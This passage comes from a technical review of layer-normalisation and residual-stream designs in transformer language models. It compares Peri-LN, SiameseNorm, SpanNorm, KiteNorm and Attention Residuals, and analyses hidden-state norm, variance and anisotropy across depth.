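The Pre-LN formula overstates the difference because it treats the stream as if it were the logits and omits the final norm, which multiplies the gradient by a further factor proportional to 1/‖x + a‖. With this factor, a Pre-LN gradient also stops growing when a makes up most of the stream, but a sudden rise in h still raises the gradient in proportion when x is much longer than a.

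Kan and colleagues make a related argument that applies to every layer. If weight growth makes the output of a Pre-LN sub-layer ten times larger, the sub-layer's Jacobian also becomes ten times larger. The gradient for earlier layers passes through a product of such terms, so large values can compound. In Peri-LN, the derivative of the output normalisation shrinks by the same factor of ten and cancels the increase, so the sub-layer's sensitivity doesn't depend on the size of its output before normalisation.

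### Peri-LN in experiments

Kim and colleagues trained each design on 30 billion tokens with five random seeds. They gave Peri-LN the learning rate that worked best for Pre-LN. The accuracy is an average over five tasks, and the averages leave out runs that diverged:

| Parameters | Loss, Pre-LN | Loss, Peri-LN | Accuracy, Pre-LN | Accuracy, Peri-LN | Diverged runs, Pre-LN | Diverged runs, Peri-LN |
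|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400M | 3.43 | 3.34 | 49.7% | 51.6% | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 1.5B | 3.29 | 3.18 | 53.7% | 56.6% | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 3.2B | 3.20 | 3.11 | 56.7% | 58.6% | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Post-LN did far worse, with a loss of 4.43 even at 3.2 billion parameters.

Much of the accuracy gap comes from unlucky Pre-LN runs. The best Pre-LN seed scored 51.3 per cent in the smallest model, 55.6 in the middle one and 57.9 in the largest, each within a point of the Peri-LN average. Comparing Pre-LN's best seed with Peri-LN's average favours Pre-LN, but the small differences suggest that the main benefit of Peri-LN in these tests was reliability.

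The learning rate of 0.002 was also high, at about 12 times the published rate for the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 and more than three times the rate at which Pre-LN diverged in the NormFormer experiments. A lower rate might have prevented some of the failures. However, the sudden gradient spikes also occurred in Pre-LN at low learning rates, and extending the warm-up from 10 to 30 per cent of training did not reduce them.

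Kan and colleagues found the same difference in reliability in the smallest GPT-2. Pre-LN diverged in one of five runs with weight decay and in three of five without it, while Peri-LN never diverged. In larger models that trained successfully, Peri-LN did not improve validation loss, which was 2.91 compared with 2.90 for Pre-LN at 774 million parameters, and 2.89 compared with 2.88 at 1.5 billion. All the settings had been tuned for Pre-LN, which may have put Peri-LN at a disadvantage.

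### Which open models normalise outputs

OLMo 2, Gemma 2 and GLM-4 use Peri-LN, and Kan and colleagues report that Gemma 3 does too. Llama 3 kept Pre-LN. The developers of OLMo 2, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 published little explanation for their choice, so adoption is not strong evidence for any particular theory of why Peri-LN works. Both papers on Peri-LN date from 2025, so they don't cover the open models of 2026.

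OLMo 2 uses a variant that combines output norms with norms on the queries and keys, which serve in place of the usual input norm in attention. This makes it closer to Swin V2 than to Sandwich-LN. Kim and colleagues found it about as good and as stable as full Peri-LN, though slightly worse in their two smaller models.

### Limited outputs and a growing sum

Output norms limit the size of each addition to the stream, but the additions still accumulate. Liu and colleagues wrote that their placement stops activations from accumulating with depth, yet they stabilised training in their two largest models by adding another norm on the main path after every six layers. This extra norm would have little purpose if the stream's length stayed constant.

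Kan and colleagues express the limit precisely. If D is the number of layers, the average absolute value of the coordinates after the last layer is at most

r₀ + 2D(γ_max + β_max)

where r₀ is the root mean square of the starting vectors, and γ_max and β_max are the largest gain and bias of any output norm. With 24 layers, gains of at most 1 and no bias, the coordinates can rise by no more than 48 on average. But a single gain of 10 anywhere in the network raises this limit to 480. The gains are free to grow during training, so the design itself sets no fixed ceiling.

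The 46-layer Gemma discussed earlier shows how much the gains can raise the limit. Its mean norm rose by about 28,300 between layer 0 and layer 42, so the 84 sub-layers in between must have added vectors with an average norm of at least 336, and more if the vectors did not all point in the same direction. If the model is Gemma 2 27B, which has 4,608 coordinates, output normalisation with a gain of 1 would produce vectors with a norm of about 68. The trained outputs would then be at least about five times as long on average.

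Holding every output gain at 1 prevents this increase. When Kim and colleagues did this, training had fewer gradient spikes and a lower loss than in Pre-LN, so output normalisation helps even without adjustable gains. But the stream still grew, and since later outputs could not become longer, each successive deep layer changed the stream's direction less. Models with trainable gains avoided much of this weakening and reached a lower loss. The difference in loss was small, but it supports the view that larger outputs in later layers are useful.

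Kan and colleagues limited the sum another way, by multiplying each normalised output by 0.1 before adding it to the stream. In GPT-2 XL, the stream grew far less with depth, and the validation loss fell from 2.89 to 2.87, just below the 2.88 of Pre-LN. Output gains ten times larger would completely undo the change, so the smaller factor doesn't restrict what the network can compute. Any benefit must come from where training starts and how quickly the gains change.

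## Normalising or replacing the residual sum

Normalising a sub-layer's output limits what it adds to the residual stream, but the additions still accumulate across layers. In 2026, some research groups put normalisation back on the main path, as in Post-LN, while others replaced the plain sum with a weighted combination of earlier outputs. If a large residual-stream norm weakens deep layers, designs that limit the norm should do better than those that let it grow.

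Post-LN keeps the residual stream's norm small, but its gradients have to pass through a normalisation layer at every sub-layer. *KiteNorm* (Trochelmann, Movahedi et al., 2026) proves that one such layer multiplies a gradient by at most γ_max/σ, where γ_max is the largest gain and σ is the standard deviation of the vector before normalisation. With gains of 1 and σ = 1.2, this limit is 0.83. A 48-layer model has 96 sub-layers, so the gradient along the main path would shrink by a factor of at least 40 million. With σ = 1.01, the minimum shrinkage is only a factor of 2.6. A design that normalises the main path therefore needs a σ very close to 1 or another route for the gradient.

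### SiameseNorm: two streams

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SiameseNorm*, added another route. Their design keeps two streams, X and Y, which both start as the token's embedding. Each sub-layer F reads both and writes the same output O to both:

O = F(X + Norm(Y))

X ← Norm(X + O)

Y ← Y + O

X behaves like a Post-LN stream and Y like a Pre-LN stream. After the last layer, the model adds X to a normalised copy of Y. Every sub-layer still receives a gradient through Y, which has no normalisation on its main path, even if the gradients through X become tiny. The full design also normalises the combined input of F and multiplies O by 1/√(l + 1) in layer l before adding it to X.

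Li and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. In their language models, the X stream follows HybridNorm, a Post-LN variant that also normalises the queries, keys and values in attention. These are the perplexities at three learning rates:

| Design | 0.0004 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-LN | 12.61 | Diverged | – |
| HybridNorm | 10.91 | Diverged | Diverged |
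| Pre-LN | 11.21 | 10.84 | 10.89 |
| Peri-LN | 11.25 | 10.84 | 10.89 |
| SiameseNorm | 10.57 | 10.43 | 10.48 |

SiameseNorm did best at every learning rate and was still ahead after 350 billion tokens, at 9.42 against 9.67 for Pre-LN. At the highest learning rate, average accuracy over seven tasks rose from 52.9 to 55.6 per cent, but about 60 per cent of that rise came from one arithmetic test. The average gain on the other six tasks was 1.2 points.

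The growing, unnormalised Y stream seems worth keeping. When Li and colleagues gave HybridNorm the same 1/√(l + 1) scaling, it trained stably at a learning rate of 0.001 and reached a perplexity of 10.65, better than Pre-LN. Adding the Y stream lowered perplexity by another 0.22. But the X stream has more influence on the prediction. Alone, it gave the same top token as the whole model 42.6 per cent of the time, compared with 16.2 per cent for Y.

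SiameseNorm's advantage over Pre-LN also grew with depth, from 1.32 points of perplexity at 10 layers to 2.04 at 80, in models with about 390 million parameters. That fits the idea that deep Pre-LN models waste layers, although SiameseNorm's own perplexity was worse at 80 layers (15.98) than at 33 (15.64).

In a side experiment that tested the length of the stream more directly, Li and colleagues added an RMSNorm without gains right after the embedding in an ordinary Pre-LN model. This lengthened the starting vector from about 2 to about 45 and flattened the growth over the early layers, but perplexity got worse by 0.4.

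A likely reason is that the early layers were now adding their outputs to a stream that already had a large norm. An output of norm 5 at right angles to the stream turns a vector of norm 2 by 68 degrees, but it turns a vector of norm 45 by only 6. So a flat norm profile isn't good in itself, and steep growth in the first layers may just mean that they can rewrite a short embedding.

### SpanNorm: one normalisation per layer

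Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SpanNorm*, kept a single stream and made a small change to Post-LN. If x is the input of a whole layer, the update is

y = Norm(x + Attention(x))

x ← Norm(x + MLP(y))

In the last line, SpanNorm adds the MLP output to x, whereas Post-LN would add it to y. Adding it to x lets the gradient bypass the normalisation after attention. If each normalisation divides the gradient by σ, the gradient shrinks over L layers by a factor of σ^L instead of σ^(2L). For 128 layers and σ = 1.05, that factor is about 500 instead of 270,000.

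A 500-fold loss would still be serious, so Wang and colleagues also initialise the output matrices of attention and the MLP at a scale proportional to 1/√L. If an unscaled output has variance 1 and is independent of the stream, σ² is 1 + 1/L, and the total loss approaches a factor of √e, or about 1.6, as the network gets deeper.

The same calculation gives a factor of only e, about 2.7, for Post-LN, which should be harmless. But Post-LN failed to train at 5 billion parameters even with this initialisation. The problem presumably starts during training, when outputs grow and σ rises with them. SpanNorm's shorter path would help at that stage.

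SpanNorm beat Pre-LN at every size that Wang and colleagues trained. In a 64-layer model with 5 billion parameters, SpanNorm reached a perplexity of 11.8 on Wikipedia text, compared with 12.5 for Pre-LN, 12.3 for Peri-LN and 13.6 for LayerNorm Scaling. With 128 layers and 6.5 billion parameters, SpanNorm lowered perplexity from Pre-LN's 11.9 to 10.4 and raised average accuracy from 64.4 to 68.4 per cent, while Post-LN and HybridNorm failed. In very narrow models with 384 coordinates, SpanNorm's training loss kept falling with each doubling of depth from 32 to 512 layers.

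Li and colleagues found a smaller advantage when they tested SpanNorm in their 1.3-billion-parameter models. SpanNorm beat Pre-LN at the lowest learning rate (11.00 against 11.21), roughly matched it at the middle one (10.86 against 10.84), and diverged at the highest. Pre-LN improved at the higher rates, so an advantage measured at one learning rate may shrink when Pre-LN is trained at its best rate. However, these models were much shallower than the 128-layer one, and SpanNorm should help most in deep models.

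### KiteNorm: a penalty on variance

Trochelmann and colleagues kept a normalisation after every sub-layer and tried to hold σ near 1 throughout training. With L layers, and therefore 2L sub-layers, their update is

x ← Norm(x + F(Norm(x)) / (2L))

Each Norm has one learned gain and one learned bias for the whole vector instead of a separate pair for each coordinate. In a 48-layer model, the design divides every output by 96 before adding it. If the undivided output is independent of the stream and equally long, σ starts at 1.00005, and the 96 outer normalisations together reduce the gradient by half a per cent.

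Training can still make the outputs larger, so the loss includes a penalty equal to the average of max(0, σ² − 1) over all tokens and sub-layers. The penalty is zero while the variance stays below 1. Without it, a 96-layer model diverged late in training at a learning rate of 0.005. The penalty does not guarantee that gradients won't vanish, because γ_max/σ is only an upper limit.

They tuned the learning rate separately for each design and trained 48-layer models with three random seeds:

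| Design | Best perplexity | Worst perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Post-LN | 24.81 | 24.88 |
| Peri-LN | 21.37 | 21.70 |
| Pre-LN with scaled initialisation | 20.24 | 20.34 |
| LayerNorm Scaling | 19.83 | 19.97 |
| KiteNorm | 19.08 | 19.16 |

The gaps are much larger than the variation between seeds. KiteNorm also beat Pre-LN at every depth from 3 to 96 layers, and at 1.3 billion parameters it reached 14.93 against Pre-LN's 15.46, with each design at its best learning rate.

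These results are good evidence that a normalised main path can work, but weaker evidence for the dilution argument that deep layers suffer because their relative updates are small. KiteNorm starts with relative updates of about 1 per cent or less, whereas the last of 96 independent, equally large outputs in an ordinary Pre-LN stream would have a relative update of about 10 per cent. Adding the same variance penalty to Pre-LN also brought no improvement, so limiting the stream's variance is not enough to reproduce KiteNorm's gains.

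### How Attention Residuals work

The Kimi Team (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, dropped the running sum altogether. The team, which belongs to the Chinese company Moonshot AI, applied attention to earlier layers instead of earlier tokens. For each token, the full version works as follows:

1. The model keeps the embedding v₀ and the output vᵢ of every earlier sub-layer as separate vectors.
2. Sub-layer l has one learned vector w_l and gives each earlier vector the score w_l · RMSNorm(vᵢ). The RMSNorm prevents long outputs from winning merely because they are long.
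3. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights αᵢ that add up to 1.
4. The sub-layer receives h_l = α₀v₀ + α₁v₁ + … + α_(l−1)v_(l−1), normalises it as usual, and computes its own output v_l.

Because h_l is a weighted average, it can never be longer than the longest vector being averaged, however many layers come before. But nothing limits the length of the individual outputs. Although w_l is the same for every token, the weights differ between tokens because the scores also depend on the vectors vᵢ.

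Training starts with every w_l at zero, which makes all the attention weights equal. h_l is then the Pre-LN stream divided by l, and the normalisation inside the sub-layer cancels the division. An untrained model with Attention Residuals therefore computes exactly what a Pre-LN model with the same parameters computes, and the gradients for those parameters are the same too. Scaling down the stream has no effect by itself, so any gain has to come from the unequal attention weights the model learns.

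Storing every output takes a lot of memory when a large model is split across many processors. The block version adds up the outputs within each block of sub-layers as usual and applies attention only to the embedding, the sums of finished blocks and the current block's partial sum. In models with 16 layers (32 sub-layers), the full version lowered the loss from 1.766 to 1.737, and the block version with four sub-layers per block lowered it to 1.746.

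*Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) describes a variant that runs several independent softmaxes over the earlier outputs without adding parameters. The Kimi Team had tried something similar with 16 sets of weights in the block version, and the loss rose from 1.746 to 1.752.

### Results at larger scale

The Kimi Team's largest test used a mixture-of-experts model with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token, and 54 sub-layers grouped into nine blocks. In the ordinary model, output magnitudes increased steadily with depth and the earliest layers had disproportionately large gradients. With Attention Residuals, magnitudes rose within each block and fell back at the start of the next, and the gradients were much more even.

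After 1.4 trillion tokens of training, the model with Attention Residuals scored higher than the one without on 14 of 15 benchmarks and tied on the other. MMLU rose from 73.5 to 74.6 per cent, a set of maths problems from 53.5 to 57.1, and GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, from 36.9 to 44.4. The GPQA gain is the largest of these three, but it is also one of the noisiest results because the test has only 198 questions. In a series of smaller models, the block version matched the loss of ordinary models trained with 1.25 times as much compute, even though the Kimi Team had chosen the training settings to suit the ordinary models.

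The Alice AI Team at the Russian company Yandex used Attention Residuals in its 80-billion-parameter model, described in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026). The team warns that held-out loss predicted benchmark rankings poorly, which is a reason not to judge these designs by small differences in loss alone.

*Depth Memory* (González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) tuned the learning rate separately for each design. With 1.5 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the block version reached a perplexity of 9.26, compared with 9.48 for Pre-LN. The difference in loss is about 0.023, similar to what the Kimi Team found in its smaller models.

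Luo, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Delta Attention Residuals*, got the opposite result. Their own implementation of Attention Residuals was worse than the baseline at 7.6 billion parameters, with a perplexity of 18.58 against 17.43. But they trained for only 10,000 steps, or about 1.3 billion tokens, and they describe the stored vectors as cumulative states, whereas the Kimi Team's formula uses the individual outputs. Their result is therefore weak evidence of how the original method performs in a full training run.

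### Growth in proportion to depth

The Kimi Team motivates its design by claiming that the norm of a Pre-LN stream grows in proportion to depth. If the outputs are equal in size, this requires all of them to be aligned. Wang and colleagues instead take the variance to be proportional to depth, so the norm grows as the square root of depth, as it does for independent outputs. Deep layers would then be diluted far less than the Kimi Team's claim implies. In the earlier example with 48 outputs, the last relative update was 14 per cent for independent outputs and 2 per cent for aligned ones.

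Trained models need not follow either law. Li and colleagues describe the growth in their Pre-LN model as nearly exponential. The Kimi Team observes that later layers learn larger outputs to keep their influence, which violates both laws' assumption that layer outputs are equal in size.

### Hyper-connections

Hyper-connections widen the stream instead of shortening it. Each token has several parallel residual streams, often four, which form the columns of a matrix X. A sub-layer reads a weighted mixture of the streams and computes an output δ, and the model then updates all the streams together:

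X ← XA + δbᵀ

The matrix A mixes the streams, and the vector b sets how much of δ goes to each. The model computes both from the current streams, so they differ between tokens. If A amplifies the streams even slightly, the effect compounds over many layers. Manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC) prevent this by keeping the entries of A non-negative and making every row and column sum to approximately 1.

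Under this constraint, mixing moves content between streams but leaves their total unchanged. Adding up the columns of X gives a single vector T, and with exact row sums the update becomes

T ← T + (b₁ + … + bₙ)δ

The total therefore still accumulates outputs, as a Pre-LN stream does. The weights in b can shrink the additions, but nothing rescales the total to a standard size. This makes mHC a useful comparison for Attention Residuals, because it lets layers draw flexibly on earlier content without a fixed limit on the size of the total.

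mHC and the block version of Attention Residuals perform about equally well. The Kimi Team's 16-layer models reached a loss of 1.747 with mHC and 1.746 with the block version. In the tuned comparison by González-Martínez and colleagues, the perplexities at 1.5 billion parameters were 9.25 and 9.26. The original hyper-connections are less reliable. Li and colleagues found that hyper-connections raised average accuracy from 52.9 to 53.8 per cent after 100 billion tokens, but after 350 billion tokens they scored 56.5 per cent, below Pre-LN's 57.2.

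### Gains without a shorter stream

The Kimi Team's ablations separate the length of a sub-layer's input from the choice of earlier outputs better than the main results do. All of these models have 16 layers:

| How a sub-layer combines earlier outputs | Limits the length of its input | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum (Pre-LN) | No | 1.766 |
| Softmax over the last eight outputs and the embedding | Yes | 1.764 |
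| Sigmoid weights over all earlier outputs | No | 1.741 |
| Softmax over all earlier outputs | Yes | 1.737 |

A sigmoid gives each output its own weight between 0 and 1. These weights need not add up to 1, so the combined vector can grow with depth, yet this version kept 86 per cent of the gain. The softmax over only the last eight outputs limits the vector's length as strictly as the full version, but it gained almost nothing. This isn't a perfect test, because removing access to older outputs may have cancelled some benefit from the shorter vector. Still, the loss depended much more on which outputs a layer could use than on whether their combination had a limited length.

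It is less clear that the weights need to vary between tokens. The Kimi Team emphasises this variation because DenseFormer, an earlier design with fixed learned weights, did not improve the loss in the same test (1.767). But when the team replaced the scores in its own design with fixed learned weights, the loss was 1.749, so the design kept more than half of its full improvement.

Other designs improve on Pre-LN without changing the plain sum. Luo and colleagues add a softmax-weighted average of earlier outputs to each sub-layer's input. This lowered perplexity from 17.43 to 16.00 at 7.6 billion parameters, though in the same very short runs.

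González-Martínez and colleagues provide a better-controlled example with Linear Depth Memory, which keeps the ordinary residual stream and adds a fixed-size matrix that stores earlier outputs. Each sub-layer receives the stream plus what it retrieves from the matrix. At 1.5 billion parameters, a model with this design reached a perplexity of 9.15, better than both mHC and the block version of Attention Residuals.

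Removing the plain sum from this design made it perform worse than Pre-LN in models with 400 million parameters. Perplexity was 1.10 worse when sub-layers received only what they retrieved from the matrix, and 0.09 worse when the latest output replaced the stream after every sub-layer. A growing sum is evidently compatible with the best result in this comparison, and this design needed it to beat Pre-LN.

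SpanNorm and KiteNorm are stronger evidence for bounding the stream, since they improve on Pre-LN without giving layers selective access to earlier outputs. But each normalisation on the main path also shrinks earlier layers' contributions relative to later ones and changes the gradients that every weight receives. KiteNorm also adds an initial scaling and a single gain per normalisation layer, both of which affect training. An experiment that isolates the effect of the stream's length would have to change the length while keeping the relative updates and the gradients the same. In Pre-LN, multiplying the whole stream and every layer's output by one constant does this, and the predictions stay the same.

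## Variance and direction of final-layer representations

Multiplying the residual stream of a Pre-LN transformer by a constant does not change the model's predictions, but it multiplies every variance by the square of that constant. So when final-layer vectors vary more than earlier ones, it may simply be because they are longer.

When a vector's coordinates average close to zero, their variance is approximately proportional to the vector's squared norm, so the rise in coordinate variance with depth is essentially the same thing as norm growth.

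The variance of a token's vectors across contexts need not rise with their norm. Suppose a token has the vectors (0, 1) and (0, −1) in two contexts, and a layer adds (10, 0) to both. The norm rises from 1 to about 10, but the average also moves by (10, 0), so each vector stays the same distance from the average and the variance stays at 1. The variance changes only if the layer adds different vectors in different contexts.

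### Splitting the squared norm into three parts

For a single token type, the mean squared norm Q is the squared norm of the average vector, M, plus the across-context variance, V. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira extend this to the set X of all vectors at a layer. Let μ be the average of the whole set, μₜ the average for token type t, Vₜ that type's across-context variance, and pₜ the share of vectors that belong to it. Then

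Q(X) = M(X) + V_W(X) + V_B(X)

M(X) = ‖μ‖², V_W(X) = Σ pₜVₜ, V_B(X) = Σ pₜ‖μₜ − μ‖²

M is large when the whole cloud of vectors lies far from the origin. V_W is the variance within token types, and V_B is the variance between them. Both variances give common tokens more weight than rare ones.

As an example, take two token types with two contexts each and vectors of three coordinates. The first coordinate is the same for every vector, the sign of the second depends on the token type, and the sign of the third depends on the context:

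| | Early layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors | (2, ±2, ±1) | (12, ±3, ±4) |
| Norm of each vector | 3 | 13 |
| Q | 9 | 169 |
| M | 4 (44%) | 144 (85%) |
| V_B, between types | 4 (44%) | 9 (5%) |
| V_W, within types | 1 (11%) | 16 (9%) |
| V_W as a share of total variance | 20% | 64% |

Total variance rises from 5 in the early layer to 25 in the late layer, but the vectors are much closer together relative to their length. Most of the variance is between the two token types in the early layer, and between contexts of the same type in the late layer.

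### The trend in BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2

Yamagiwa and Shimodaira computed these quantities for two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, with 110 to 355 million parameters. They used 739,106 sentences from a collection of books, which gave about 12 million vectors and 24,000 token types per model.

The real models changed in the same way as the example. With depth, M generally made up a larger share of Q, and in all six models the within-type share of the total variance rose while the between-type share fell. In GPT-2, the total variance rose until the final layer, although its share of Q fell. Later vectors therefore vary more in one sense that doesn't depend on length, because the differences between contexts of the same token are larger relative to the differences between token types.

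Norm growth can't be the general cause of this change in proportions, because the change also occurs in BERT and RoBERTa, which are Post-LN models and normalise the stream at the end of every layer.

Normalisation affects the relationship between M and V. If Q is nearly the same for every token type, a type with a larger variance must have an average closer to the origin. In the middle layer of RoBERTa-large, a regression of V on M across token types had a slope of −1.008 and explained 99.9 per cent of the variation in V. In GPT-2, which does not normalise the stream between layers, the slope was never steeper than about −0.2, and M explained at most about half of the variation.

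In GPT-2, total variance and between-type variance rise at every layer except the last. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira suggest that final-layer vectors differ because the training objective and the logit calculation act on them directly. The difference may also have a more mundane cause in the software.

### The last hidden state in common software

Many researchers, including Yamagiwa and Shimodaira, obtain hidden states from Hugging Face's Transformers library, which can return a list of the embedding followed by one vector per layer. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, checked the library's code for Llama and Qwen2 in version 5.19.0 and found that only the last entry in the list is taken after the final norm.

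A 32-layer Llama model returns 33 vectors, the last of which is the output of layer 32 after normalisation. A plot of these vectors against depth therefore shows the residual stream only up to layer 31. To get the unnormalised output of layer 32, one has to record it directly from that layer, as Shin did.

GPT-2 also has a final LayerNorm. Its 12-layer version returns 13 vectors, but the count alone doesn't show whether the last one comes from before or after the LayerNorm. A user asked this question in the Hugging Face forum thread *Last layer hidden state*.

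The measurements suggest that the final-layer representations were taken after the final LayerNorm. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of the unnormalised coordinates is still rising at the last layer, where it reaches almost 16. A LayerNorm with gains of 1 would reduce the standard deviation to 1 and cut the variance about 256-fold. Even with gains of 5, the variance would fall about tenfold. The variance could also stop rising because the vectors converge in the last layer, but the LayerNorm is enough to explain it.

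Dividing by Q doesn't fully solve the problem, because learned gains in the normalization layer can change the proportions as well as the size. In the late layer of the example, an RMSNorm with gains of 1 shrinks every vector by the same factor, so total variance falls from 25 to 0.44 while all the percentages stay the same. If the gains are 0.5, 2 and 2, the vectors point in the directions (6, ±6, ±8), and M's share of Q drops from 85 to 26 per cent. In GPT-2, the LayerNorm's bias can shift the proportions further.

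### Published final-layer norms

The artefact matters for norms that other papers may want to reuse. Park, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection*, plotted the norm of the last token's vector at the "final layer" and found values around 140 for Llama 3.1 8B and 300 to 330 for Qwen2.5 7B. They connect the narrow range to RMSNorm, so these are almost certainly norms after the final normalisation. Shin measured the same two models before it:

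| Model | Median before the final norm | Typical value after it | Change | √d | Gain implied by the later value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | About 74 | About 140 | × 1.9 | 64 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 547 | 300 to 330 | × 0.55 to 0.60 | 60 | 5.0 to 5.5 |

The ratios are approximate, because Shin used the instruction-tuned versions and different prompts. Still, the final normalization appears to nearly double the length of Llama's vectors and to shorten Qwen's by more than a third. A norm curve plotted from the library's default output would therefore jump at the end for Llama and fall for Qwen, although the last layer causes neither change. The normalization also distorts comparisons between the models. Qwen's vectors are about seven times as long as Llama's before it, but only a little more than twice as long afterwards.

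The narrow range doesn't show that these models keep the length of their streams constant, because RMSNorm removes the length of its input.

The same arithmetic applies to the 46-layer Gemma, whose mean norm rises to 42,900 at the last layer. If the model has 4,608 coordinates, the final normalization layer would need a typical gain of about 630 to produce that value. That is far above the gains in Llama and Qwen, so the measurement was probably taken before the final normalization, and the late rise is probably real.

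BERT has no separate final norm, but the LayerNorm inside its last layer has a similar effect. *TNCSE* (2025) reports that in SimCSE-BERT, a version trained to produce sentence embeddings, the norms of the last hidden states are almost always between 14 and 16. The typical norm is about 22 for the token types that Yamagiwa and Shimodaira list from the sixth layer of ordinary BERT. The whole difference could come from the gains of the two layers' LayerNorms, which SimCSE's extra training may have altered.

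### Anisotropy and its early history

Anisotropy is the tendency of vectors to cluster in a narrow range of directions instead of spreading out evenly. The usual measure is the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen vectors, which is near 0 for an even spread and 1 if all the vectors point the same way.

This measure is closely related to the decomposition. The average dot product of two independently chosen vectors is ‖μ‖², or M. If all the vectors have the same length, dividing by Q turns this into the average cosine, so

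average cosine = M/Q

In the example, the average cosine rises from 0.44 to 0.85. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) also measures the norm of the average vector divided by the average norm. For vectors of equal length, this ratio is √(M/Q), which gives 0.67 and 0.92 for the same data. Papers that use different measures can therefore report quite different numbers for equally aligned vectors.

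*Lost in State Space* (2026) traces work on anisotropy to two 2019 studies, one by Ethayarajh on BERT and GPT-2 and one by Gao and colleagues, who linked anisotropy to the way training shapes the embeddings. Later work found an average cosine of about 0.99 between BERT's sentence vectors. Ethayarajh and others found that vectors of random words became more similar with depth, while vectors of the same word in different sentences became less similar. Both trends would be expected if M and V_W take up growing shares, as Yamagiwa and Shimodaira found.

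### Recent measurements

The early finding that anisotropy rises with depth doesn't hold consistently in newer models. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compared last-token vectors from different prompts and left out the last layer, which avoids the final-norm artefact. Their average cosine similarity stayed roughly constant with depth, at about 0.2 in Llama and Mistral models and 0.8 in Pythia. An earlier study reported rising similarity in Llama, but it compared tokens from the same prompt, which one would expect to become more alike as attention mixes information between them.

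*Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) found a different pattern in Llama models, where the similarity between randomly sampled words rises sharply at the second layer and then falls. Massive activations also appear at layer 2 in LLaMA2-7B, so they may be involved in the rise.

The broadest recent comparison is by Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*. They gave 21 models the same 1,012 sentences in ten languages. At the layer where each model's languages overlapped most, they measured the average cosine and counted how many directions they needed to cover 98 per cent of the variance around the average:

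| Model | Average cosine | Directions for 98% of variance | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 0.99 | 3,477 | 4,096 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.90 | 1,702 | 2,048 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.95 | 2 | 4,096 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 2 | 4,096 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.99 | 2 | 2,048 |

OPT and Qwen3 have the same average cosine but very different geometry. OPT's vectors share a large common component, and the differences between them spread over most of the available directions. In Qwen3, the differences lie almost entirely in a plane. They could even lie along a line, because the method never counts fewer than two directions.

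A few tokens with massive activations could produce this result. If one vector in 30 is 100 times as long as the others and points in its own direction, that direction alone accounts for more than 99 per cent of the variance. Ordinary tokens in Qwen3 may therefore differ in more than two ways, even though the count is two. A simple classifier could still identify the language with 96 to 99 per cent accuracy from the directions outside the plane.

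High anisotropy doesn't seem to harm these models either. Qwen3 and SmolLM3 were the most anisotropic by these measures and also the best at transferring a task learned in English to other languages.

### Direction in the last layers

Some measurements suggest that hidden states spread out again near the output. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) finds that the similarity between hidden states from related inputs levels off in the middle layers and declines in the final ones.

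*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) measures the spread with the entropy −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the fraction of the total squared length that lies along the i-th main direction. The exponential of this entropy is an effective count of directions. In the earlier example with three coordinates, this count falls from 2.6 in the early layer to 1.7 in the late one, mainly because the common component takes up more of the squared length. In Pythia-410M, the entropy of the tokens within a prompt dips strongly in the middle layers, so the token representations are more spread out in the last layers than in the middle ones.

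Final-norm gains can also produce such a change. In the example with gains of 0.5, 2 and 2, the average cosine drops from 0.85 to 0.26 even if the last layer changes nothing. But the final norm can affect only the last entry in a list of hidden states, so it can't explain a change that begins several layers earlier. When Holmström and colleagues limited their language classifier to the main directions of variance, it did no better than chance at layers 7 to 19 of 30 in BLOOM-7.1B and at layers 1 to 28 of 36 in SmolLM3-3B. The main directions therefore change well before the final norm in both models.

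A change confined to the last entry is harder to interpret. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) measured how closely the distances between vectors resemble distances along a tree. For each Qwen2.5 model in each subject area, the final layer was more tree-like than the middle layers. If the final vectors came from the library's default output, the gains may have contributed to that difference.

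The best check is to measure the vectors before and after the final norm. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) made this comparison in diffusion language models, which generate text by refining many positions at once. It used probes, small classifiers trained to predict from the hidden states whether the model's answer was correct, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In DiffuCoder-7B, the best layer scored 0.842, the raw final layer 0.838 and the normalised final layer 0.816. Most of the apparent decline therefore came from normalisation, although this test normalised an average over tokens instead of each token separately. In LLaDA-flash, the decline came from the layers themselves, since the score fell from 0.800 at the best layer to 0.684 at the raw final layer, and normalising each token raised it slightly, to 0.698.

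## What the last layers compute

The output of a middle layer goes to every layer above it, but the output of the last MLP goes only to the final norm and the unembedding. The last layer also has no attention above it, so what it writes at one token can affect only the prediction made at that token. An earlier layer can write something that doesn't help predict the next token but helps predict a much later one.

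The training signal also changes with depth. In the untrained Pre-LN network from the NormFormer gradient calculation, which has 48 MLPs and no attention, part of the gradient for a layer's output comes straight from the final norm, and the rest arrives through later layers. The direct part makes up 16 per cent of the expected squared gradient at layer 6, 52 per cent at layer 24 and all of it at layer 48. So next-token prediction shapes the last layers most directly, but in this calculation the change is gradual right up to the last layer.

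### Confidence and the final norm

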